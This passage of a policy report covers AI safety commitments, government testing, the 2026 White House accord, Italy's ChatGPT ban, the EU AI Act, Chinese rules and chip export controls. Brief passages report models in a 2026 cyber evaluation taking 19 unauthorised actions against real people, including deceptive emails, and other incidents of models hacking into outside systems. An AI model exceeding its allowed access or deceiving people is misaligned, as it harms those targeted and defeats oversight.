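Watermarking had the highest average, 92 percent, but this is misleading because half of the companies made no audio or image models and got all four points by default, the same number Apple earned on the whole test. Without the watermarking questions, the overall average would be about 47 percent.

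The companies' scores on individual questions roughly follow their interests. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and only those two had tested for every risk named in the commitments. No company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

### Disclosure, conduct and the missing comparison

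A company scored zero in this study if it published too little, whether or not it had kept its promise. Only one of the eight promises, public reporting, required publication. The low score for protecting model weights is the clearest example, since developers have strong commercial reasons to guard their weights and good security reasons not to describe how. Some of the eleven companies that scored zero hardly develop models. Still, at least one company earned each of the three points, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves.

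A point can also be too generous, since the researchers credited any constructive step, even if the company did other things that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

The study also doesn't show what the companies would have done without signing. OpenAI, for example, had outsiders test GPT-4 before it signed, so its point for outside testing doesn't show that the promise changed anything. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that future signers publish a report after about six months explaining what they changed. They also recommend promises with precise goals, tailored to what each company does.

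### From Bletchley to Seoul

Before the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies in nine areas. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did so. The request clearly affected what they disclosed, since Meta and Microsoft said in the titles of their documents that they had prepared them for the summit. Whether the request changed how the companies operated is much less clear, because the policies largely described existing practice and most of the nine areas overlapped with the White House promises.

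The main addition was "responsible capability scaling", in which a company decides in advance what precautions it will take if a model reaches a given level of dangerous ability. Anthropic had published such a policy that September, and OpenAI published one in December.

At the summit, developers also supported government testing before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet let Britain's institute test a model before release, and that only Google DeepMind had allowed something close to it. Later that year, the British institute and its new American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. By the end of 2024, some of the companies at Bletchley had kept the promise for some models, and nobody could compel the others to do the same.

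At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Wang and colleagues list them as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. The list is more international than the White House's, with companies from South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, France and China.

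Each Seoul signer promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. No promise to the White House was as strict, but each Seoul signer set its own thresholds and could revise them later.

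Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published frameworks in the days before the Paris summit, xAI's as a draft. This timing is hard to explain without the Seoul promise, so it is better evidence of an effect than the scores for the 2023 commitments. The promise had a deadline and called for a published framework, which outsiders could look for. But Mistral and Zhipu were among the signers that missed the deadline, and no penalty followed. The timing also can't show whether any of the six companies ran a test that it would otherwise have skipped.

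### Government testing after 2024

OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the American institute in August 2024. The institute continued after the change of president as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026, it also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the center had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that officials could see what the underlying model could do.

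That is far more government testing than anyone had arranged by the end of 2023. Officials can report a danger, but the developer still decides whether to change the product. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* notes that the announcement came a day after reports that the administration was considering clearance of new models before release. The companies must have negotiated for longer than a day, but they may well have known what officials were considering.

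The center has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among the center's duties opposing foreign regulation that it considers burdensome to American technology. This duty gives developers another reason to stay on good terms with the center, but it is an awkward one for a body that also looks for dangers in their models.

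Testing can itself cause harm. In July 2026, Britain's institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and turned off important safeguards for a cybersecurity evaluation. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including sending deceptive emails. A developer that lets testers use a model without safeguards has to consider that it may be blamed for the result.

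### When a request has a threat behind it

Fortune (2026) reported that the June 2026 order's 30-day limit on voluntary review was shorter than some in the industry had expected. A short review burdens developers less, so they need less persuasion to agree to it. However, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access.

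On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it did this at the government's request, "instead of the open access launch we were planning on". The administration approved a broad launch in early July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that after the action against Anthropic, such requests were voluntary in name only. The think tank is critical of the administration, and it can't prove that OpenAI feared the same treatment. But Altman's statement provides evidence that is usually missing, because he said what OpenAI would have done without the request. The request delayed a general release by about two weeks.

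According to Nolan's sources, the confidential review framework of August covers closed models but not those with downloadable weights. Some developers of open models fear that customers will prefer products that look government-approved. If they are right, a voluntary review could bring a company customers as well as goodwill, and a small developer without access to the scheme could not get those benefits however safe its model was.

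### The Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. All of these companies except xAI had signed the 2023 voluntary commitments. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed those commitments in July 2023, did not sign the accord.

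The signers agreed to four layers of control, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length. Each company monitors its models during training and use, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, hires an outside auditor or evaluator to check it too, and appoints an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

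| Subject | Promises of 2023 | Accord of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When to look for danger | Before release | During training and deployment |
| Models that break into other systems | Testing for cyber capabilities and control of systems | Companies must ensure that models do not hack or gain access in unintended ways |
| Who checks | Staff and outside experts test the models | An internal team and an outside auditor check the company's controls |
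| Who is responsible | The company | A named kind of board committee |
| Security of weights | Protection against hackers and insiders | Not among the four layers |
| Reports to the public | Capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | Not among the four layers |
| Information for governments | Sharing of safety information | Not among the four layers |
| Penalty | None | None |

The Accord is more specific than the 2023 commitments about how a company should organise its safety work. Monitoring during training could catch a dangerous model before its release, when the company may already be using it internally. The clause on hacking is also new, and it names an outcome to prevent, whereas in 2023 the companies had mostly promised to carry out activities. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the clause to recent incidents in which models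 from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI got into outside systems.

The new text is no more specific about how safe a model has to be. Unlike the Seoul companies, the signers did not agree on a threshold for stopping development, and each company can still choose its own speed under the audits. Outsiders could easily check whether a company has an auditor and a board committee, but not what the auditor found, because the reports go to the board. Wang and colleagues considered weak public verification the main flaw of the 2023 promises, and the new text is weaker than those promises in this respect.

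NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the Accord leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, adds that the companies have no common auditor or testing method, although they will meet regularly to develop standards. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this problem in factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. When the factories hired their own pollution auditors, many auditors falsely reported emissions just below the legal limit. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the reports became more accurate and the factories polluted less. Those factories faced a regulator that could punish them, so auditor independence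 alone might achieve less under the Accord.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and its text says the government might later turn the measures into law. The signers and officials seem to disagree about how likely that is. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. A company that expects a law to follow has reason to get its auditors and committees working before they are required, while one that expects the government to be content with the signatures has less to lose by doing the minimum.

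## Rules tied to market access in Europe and China

The European Union and China could each bar a product from their own markets, so they did not have to rely on promises from American developers. European officials cannot forbid a training run in Texas, but a developer there usually trains one model for the whole world, so a condition on selling it in Europe may also change what people elsewhere get.

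The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of EU rules beyond the EU the Brussels effect. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung applied the idea to the proposed AI Act and described two ways its rules could spread. Companies may follow EU rules worldwide because one product is cheaper to maintain than two (the de facto effect), or other governments may copy the rules into their own law (the de jure effect).

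### One version or two

A company that wants to avoid applying a costly EU rule worldwide can make a separate version for Europe, release late there, or stay out. It will sell the European version everywhere when

profit lost elsewhere by selling the EU version < cost of keeping a second version

Suppose a rule costs a developer $50 million to meet, and selling the compliant model outside Europe would lose it another $80 million. If the rule affects how the model is trained, making a separate version for Europe might require a second training run at $200 million. The developer would then sell the compliant model everywhere if Europe is worth more than $130 million to it, and stay out of Europe if that market is worth only $100 million. A rule that only requires a notice on the sign-up page is different, because a few lines of code can check where users are and show the notice only to those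 in Europe.

Siegmann and Anderljung's conditions for the first route fit this comparison. The market has to be large and served by multinational companies, and the rule has to be stricter than rules elsewhere. The regulator needs enough expertise to write workable rules and enforce them. Customers must keep buying even if compliance makes the product more expensive or worse. Maintaining two versions must also be expensive, as it is when they diverge early in development. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the effect for medical devices, for example, but less so for credit scoring, where markets are already regional. They thought developers of general-purpose models might also build in compliance so that their customers could meet the rules for high-risk products.

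Governments are more likely to copy an EU law if they trade heavily with Europe, share its aims and think the law is well made. The EU can also promote its model in international bodies or through trade agreements. Copying a European rule is easier when companies already follow it everywhere, since they have little to lose if their own government adopts it.

Siegmann and Anderljung thought the first route was unlikely for China, because many companies already make separate products for the Chinese market. They saw more potential in Chinese companies' exports.

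### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a software fault showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later, the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI withdrew the service. In Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), a statement of 12 April, the authority offered to lift the order if OpenAI met a list of conditions by the end of the month, with later deadlines for two of them. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that fined the company, records all nine conditions and what OpenAI did about each.

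| Condition | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Explain how it uses personal data for training | Published a notice |
| Show users the notice before they sign up | Added links to the home, log-in and sign-up pages |
| Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data | Cited "legitimate interest" instead |
| Let users object to training on their chats | Provided an opt-out form |
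| Let people object to training on data obtained from third parties | Provided a form for Europeans |
| Correct false personal data in answers, or delete the data if correction is impossible | Accepted requests, but said it was still researching correction |
| Turn away minors on the basis of the age they state | Blocked under-13s; admitted those aged 13 to 17 who said a parent had agreed |
| Plan a real age check by 31 May and introduce it by 30 September | Chose an outside supplier and told the authority on 29 September |
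| Run a publicity campaign in the Italian media, agreed with the authority | Arranged a newspaper interview and advertisements without that agreement |

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, four weeks after it went offline there. Chan (2023), in *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators' privacy demands*, reports that the authority said it did not want to hamper AI's development. Consistent with that, none of its conditions required OpenAI to retrain GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, the models behind the service. Changing the legal basis for training did not require OpenAI to remove data it had already used. The opt-outs could keep some data out of later models, but only for people who filled in the form. The order therefore changed the product and interrupted its availability in one country, while training went on much as before.

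*Theorizing the regulation of generative AI*, an academic study of the ban, calls it a flawed effort by officials who failed to recognise what is distinctive about the technology. The condition on correcting false statements supports that criticism. A language model doesn't store facts about each person in a separate record that an engineer can edit, and OpenAI had no fix to offer. The criticism applies less to the other conditions, since OpenAI met most of them within weeks.

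Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI applied the changes across Europe, not only in Italy. According to ANSA (2023), the authority said that some of the new information also reached users outside Europe. On 25 April, OpenAI gave users worldwide a setting that kept their chats out of training. Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, told Reuters that the setting came from months of earlier work and not from the ban. If so, it was not an example of the Brussels effect, although it resembles one.

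OpenAI probably complied so quickly in Italy to protect its access to the whole EU, since Italian revenue alone can hardly explain its speed. The company later complained that its €15 million fine was nearly 20 times what it had earned in Italy during the period under investigation, according to Dataconomy's *Italy slaps OpenAI with a €15M fine over GDPR breach in ChatGPT* (2024), which puts that revenue at roughly €0.8 million. The bigger danger was that other countries would follow Italy. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) lists investigations in Spain, Poland, France and several German states, and a joint European task force that began in April 2023.

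### A fine that did not survive

The €15 million fine came to about 1.58 percent of OpenAI's worldwide turnover in 2023. The authority set €9 million for faults in legal basis, transparency and age checks, and €320,000 for failing to notify it of the data leak. The remaining €5.68 million, more than a third of the fine, punished OpenAI for disobeying the order to run a publicity campaign rather than for how it had built ChatGPT. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reports that OpenAI called the decision "disproportionate" and said it would appeal.

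The Court of Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026 without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), an analysis by the Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm, explains that a company with a recognised base in an EU country answers mainly to that country's privacy regulator. OpenAI had created an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and Ireland's regulator recognised it in February 2024, nine months before the Italian decision. The case will presumably pass to Ireland. The firm advises other AI companies to treat the choice of country as "a strategic lever for risk management". This rule gave companies a reason to move their legal base in Europe, a much smaller step than moving research.

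The Cross-Border Data Forum describes the fine as the only final decision by a European privacy regulator on the period when generative AI reached the public. It also argues that informal pressure achieved more than fines, and its two best examples concern training. In June 2024, Meta paused its plan to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, easier objections and measures to remove identifying details. In August 2024, the Irish regulator went to court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. Both interventions restricted one source of training data but did not limit how large a model the companies could train, or how soon.

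### What a month without ChatGPT cost Italy

Several groups of economists have used Italy's ban on ChatGPT to measure how losing access affected users. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared more than 8,000 programmers on GitHub in Italy, Austria and France. Among those in Italy who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new software release on a given day fell by about half in the first two business days of the ban, then recovered. The usual chance was only 2.4 percent, so the absolute drop was small, and broader measures of output showed no significant change. Italians also searched more for tools to bypass internet blocks.

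A year later the same economists replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They used data on over 36,000 GitHub users, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at the four working days before the ban and the four after. They found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced programmers, who did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers became about 10 percent more likely to record some output in the first two business days after the ban. One explanation is that ChatGPT had been slowing beginners down with errors they could not recognise.

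*Beyond Code* followed 88,022 users for longer, from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT lowered programming output by 6.4 percent and the use of new programming languages by 8.4 percent. When access returned, activities such as reviewing other people's code rose by 9.6 percent. In this study, beginners gained the most productivity from ChatGPT, which contradicts the four-day result. The longer window is more informative about lasting effects, but it also allows more time for other changes in Italy. Programmers there could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, so neither study measures the effect of losing all AI tools.

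Financial markets seem to have reacted more strongly. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that Italian firms more exposed to generative AI underperformed less exposed ones by about 9 percent during the ban. A month's lost work is a hard explanation to accept, since rival chatbots were available. Investors may have feared a longer ban or stricter rules, or the exposed firms may have done badly for other reasons. Their peer-reviewed paper, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), makes a narrower comparison between Italian and foreign analysts covering the same company. The Italians issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban. Forecasts also became less accurate, and the gap between buying and selling prices for shares widened.

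Italy's block on ChatGPT harmed people in Italy, while OpenAI lost less than a month of modest revenue. Developers know that a government that blocks a popular model hurts its own users, so threats to withdraw market access may become less believable as more people depend on AI at work.

### Lobbying over a draft

The AI Act was not yet binding in 2023, but the prospect of it changed what companies said to governments. In September 2022, OpenAI told the European Commission that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, in a paper that *Time* magazine published the following June. In May 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI would leave the EU if it could not comply with the act, but two days later he wrote that it had no plans to leave. Such threats are easy to make, and Altman's quick reversal suggests that he thought the European market was worth more than the law was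 likely to cost OpenAI.

In June, the European Parliament backed duties for every foundation model. More than 150 executives, from companies including Siemens and Airbus, responded with an open letter warning that the draft would push innovative businesses and investment out of Europe. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised and advocated for Mistral, which three French researchers had founded that spring. France, Germany and Italy then opposed binding duties on models in a joint paper.

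The December agreement kept binding duties but put most of the burden on the largest models. Every provider of a general-purpose model has to prepare technical documentation, help the companies that build on its model to understand it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes such a risk above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, a tenth of the American reporting threshold. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed this threshold, although it can argue that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate smaller models as posing one.

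With this threshold, European companies won relief that their larger American competitors did not get. Mistral's published models were far below the threshold at the end of 2023, while Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute is about twice the threshold. After Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft in February 2024, some members of the European Parliament complained that the argument for protecting a European champion had also benefited Microsoft.

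There is little sign that developers trained smaller models to avoid the heavier duties. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, nearly four times the 10²⁵ threshold. It published the weights in July 2024, nine days before the act entered into force. Most of the large 2024 models for which Epoch AI has compute estimates also exceeded the threshold. A smaller company might have stayed below it without anyone noticing, but the frontier developers did not. The act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it never required permission to train.

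### The Code of Practice and the first requests

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, a year before the Commission could punish a breach. In July 2025, independent experts completed a voluntary Code of Practice that companies can use to show compliance. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Under it, developers write a safety framework, assess each model against it, and report the results to the Commission's AI Office.

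Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused altogether. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. A company that refuses to sign still has the same legal duties, but it loses a convenient way to demonstrate compliance and has to use another.

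Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and one with a turnover of €100 million up to €15 million, or 15 percent of its turnover. If the larger company put the chance of the maximum fine at 5 percent, its expected penalty would be €30 million, which it might well accept to avoid delaying an important model. Losing the European market would cost it much more, so the power to restrict access is the stronger threat if the company believes the Commission would use it.

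The EU postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It began enforcing the act's rules on models on time.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that same month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office. The duty to publish had applied to them for a year with no prospect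 of a fine, and they had evidently felt little need to hurry.

By late November, enforcement had not gone far beyond asking questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. An open letter described in the newsletter urges the EU to proceed to evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. It adds that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. Without that capacity, developers have a stronger incentive to produce good paperwork than to do good tests.

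Safety testing is the part of the act most likely to affect people outside Europe. When a developer sells the same weights everywhere, any dangerous ability it finds while preparing a report for EU regulators is also present in its American product. The developer could add a filter only for European users, but it would have to explain that choice if the danger became public elsewhere. It is hard to tell how much extra testing the code has caused, because most of its leading signers had already published safety frameworks after the Seoul summit.

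### Late releases in Europe

Europeans have had to wait for several well-known AI products.

| Product | First release elsewhere | Release in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 |
| Anthropic's Claude website | July 2023 | May 2024 |
| Llama 3.2 models that process images (Meta) | September 2024 | Meta's licence excluded users based in the EU |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 |
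| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 |

The AI Act's duties on models did not yet apply, so they cannot have directly delayed any of these launches. Google postponed Bard after the Irish privacy regulator said it had received too little information, and Apple blamed the EU's competition rules for digital platforms. Meta complained of an unpredictable regulatory environment while disputing the use of Europeans' posts for training. Sora also arrived late in Britain and Switzerland, which are outside the EU. Companies also stagger launches for commercial reasons, such as a shortage of computing power, so a gap between two launch dates does not measure the effect of regulation.

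In most of these cases, the delay affected the product more than the underlying model. European businesses could build on Claude through Anthropic's API before the public could use the website. Meta went further and withheld the model weights from Europe, but it still trained the models and released them to the rest of the world on its own schedule. A late European release costs a developer a few months of European revenue and gives it time to finish the legal work. The delay is usually much cheaper than changing a training run.

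### China's conditions for public services

The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023, while ChatGPT was still offline in Italy. The final measures, which took effect on 15 August, were considerably milder.

| Subject | April draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Development and use of generative AI for services to the public | The same services, with an explicit exemption for organisations that do not offer theirs to the public in mainland China |
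| Generated content | Had to be true and accurate | Providers take effective steps to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers take effective steps to improve these qualities |
| Prohibited output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Correct the problem, for example by retraining; no fixed deadline |
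| Security assessment and filing | All services to the public | Services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Penalties | Included fines of up to 100,000 yuan | Mostly left to existing laws |

No language model could have met the draft's standard of truth, so a company that took it literally could not have launched one. The Cyberspace Administration issued the draft alone but issued the final text with six other bodies, including the ministries for science and industry and the national planning commission. The final measures also encourage work on chips and sharing computing power. Chinese officials evidently wanted to control the chatbot output that reaches the public without giving up a domestic industry.

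The filing requirement mainly affected public release. Baidu offered Ernie Bot to users on a waiting list in March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August, about two weeks after the measures took effect. Several Chinese competitors opened their chatbots the same day. By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration had registered 302 generative AI services, so filing had become a routine requirement for doing business.

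China's rules also regulate training more closely than the Italian order did. Under technical requirements from February 2024, which companies use to prepare their security assessments, a developer must sample each source of training data and reject any source in which more than 5 percent of the material is illegal or harmful. The developer must also test that the finished model refuses at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set of acceptable ones. The first category of forbidden content is political and includes incitement to subvert state power. These rules therefore give a Chinese developer a strong incentive to train a model to avoid certain subjects, and much less incentive to study whether it might escape human control.

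Some of that training remains in the model when it is used abroad. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained further to answer questions censored in China. This would have been unnecessary if the censorship had existed only in DeepSeek's app. Siegmann and Anderljung thought this kind of spread through exports was possible. ByteDance, by contrast, runs the chatbot Doubao in China and has offered a separate one, Cici, abroad. The measures gave American developers little reason to change anything, since OpenAI and Anthropic did not offer their chatbots in mainland China.

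The exemption for work not offered to the public matters most for the speed of development. A Chinese company could train a model of any size and use it internally without a security assessment under these measures. American chip controls limited what it could train much more directly.

### Flight and imitation

Critics of European regulation argue that it drives development elsewhere, and the effects of the EU's earlier privacy law, the GDPR, give them some evidence. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found in 2022 that the law led about a third of the apps in Google's store to leave and halved the rate at which new apps arrived. Many of those apps came from small developers with little revenue to cover legal costs. A frontier developer can spread the same costs over a much larger business, so the result is more relevant to Europe's small AI companies than to OpenAI.

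Within days of the political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, Mistral announced that it had raised €385 million, so investment in the company did not collapse once the act became certain. One company is weak evidence, though, and investors may have been pleased that the final text was milder than the draft. The open letter's prediction is also weak because the act applies to models sold in the EU wherever their developers are based. Mistral could escape it only by giving up its European customers, not by moving from Paris to California. A rule on market access therefore gives developers a reason to leave the market or delay a launch, but much less reason to move their laboratories.

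Supporters hope that European rules will raise standards worldwide, and Siegmann and Anderljung add that any mistakes in them would spread as well. CSIS compared nine frameworks for frontier AI, including six American state bills and the safety chapter of the EU code. All nine call for a safety framework that is published in some form, risk assessment, and steps to reduce risks. The EU covers more models and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

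This convergence is weaker evidence of imitation than it seems, because European and American legislators may both have copied the developers. More than a year before the EU code was ready, the Seoul signers had promised to publish safety frameworks. The American bills that became law were the modest ones that resembled what companies already did, according to CSIS, while the most demanding proposals failed. South Korea's AI law of December 2024 is a better candidate for a Brussels effect, since it imposes special duties on "high-impact" uses of AI, much like the EU's rules for high-risk uses.

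The fear that regulation will drive developers away and the hope that it will raise standards both depend on the rules being burdensome. Most leading developers signed the EU code within weeks of its publication, which suggests that it contained few requirements they were unwilling to meet. A stricter code would have given them more reason both to improve their models everywhere and to keep them out of Europe.

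## Chip export controls and competition between governments

Before 2024, the United States set one hard legal limit on an input to frontier training. It was an export control, which restricts sales of specified goods or technology to foreign buyers, and it applied chiefly to China. From October 2022, companies needed a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, and officials would normally refuse one. The aim was to hold back a rival state's military and technology. Access to the chips depended on a developer's country rather than on how careful it was with its models, and American developers could buy as many as they could afford.

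### How Nvidia designed chips around the limits

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it reached limits on both performance and interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The performance limit was a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip can perform per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that a 2023 revision replaced this measure with "total processing performance", which works in much the same way. The interconnect limit was 600 gigabytes per second, according to *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) by Arent Fox, another law firm.

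Interconnect speed matters because no single chip can train a frontier model. Developers divide the work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow links leave the chips idle. A video game or a small model runs on one chip and makes little use of these links. By restricting only chips with both high processing performance and fast interconnects, officials could limit large-scale training and leave most other uses alone.

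Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for AI training, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That gives it a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its interconnect runs at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it needed a licence. About a month after the rule took effect, Nvidia was selling Chinese customers the A800, which had the same score but an interconnect speed of 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia later made a similar version of its next chip, the H100, called the H800.

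| Chip | Performance score | Interconnect (gigabytes per second) | Licence needed for China under the 2022 rule? | Under the 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the interconnect condition. Georgetown University's CSET notes that Nvidia had designed its chips for China to avoid meeting that condition. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its performance score was at least 4,800, regardless of its interconnect, or if its score was at least 1,600 and its "performance density" (the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) was at least 5.92.

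Dropping the interconnect condition was enough to cover the A800 and H800, because both chips already scored more than 4,800, though Export Compliance Daily reports that officials credited the density threshold. The density threshold closed a different gap, in which Nvidia could have split a chip into smaller ones that each scored below 4,800. Half an A100, for example, would score about 2,500, and a customer could buy two. But half a chip has the same density as a whole one, about 6.0 for the A100, so each half would still need a licence.

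Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20. The 2023 rule also required exporters to notify the government before selling certain weaker chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. For a chip with the H20's density, this requirement began at a performance score of 2,400. The H20 scored 2,368, which is 1.3 percent below that threshold.

As far as outsiders can tell, developers did not keep their models below Biden's reporting threshold the way Nvidia kept its chip below the export limit, probably because less was at stake. Crossing the reporting threshold only meant cheap paperwork, whereas a chip above the export limit lost its Chinese market. Nvidia had warned investors in August 2022 that an earlier version of the restriction put $400 million of sales at risk in a single quarter, and slowing the links on an existing chip cost far less. Nvidia could also check its chip against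 the published limits before selling any. If a government ever required a licence to train above a given amount of compute, developers would have similar reasons to stay below it.

### Stockpiles, smuggling and rented chips

Chinese companies bought the redesigned chips while they could. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s for that year, worth $1 billion, and another $4 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024. Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, stockpiled chips too. ChinaTalk's *Not All Compute is Created Equal* reports that much of Huawei's production still depends on unfinished chips it acquired from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC before the controls tightened.

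Other companies learned to get more out of the chips they had. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication and arranged the work so that the chips could calculate while they exchanged data, which partly made up for the H800's slower interconnect. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Scarcity gave DeepSeek a strong reason to do this work, but the company published its methods, so an American developer with 50 times as many chips could use them too.

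Smuggling is much harder to measure. In 2025, the think tank CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

Renting chips abroad was simpler and mostly legal, because the controls restricted shipments of chips but did not stop a Chinese company from using chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls. The institute estimates that China has computing power equivalent to 4.6 million H100 chips in 2026, including about 1 million rented abroad. It expects 8.8 million in 2027, including 2.8 million rented, with American designs supplying about 65 percent of the total. ChinaTalk estimated only 2.5 to 2.8 million in all, so all of these totals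 are rough.

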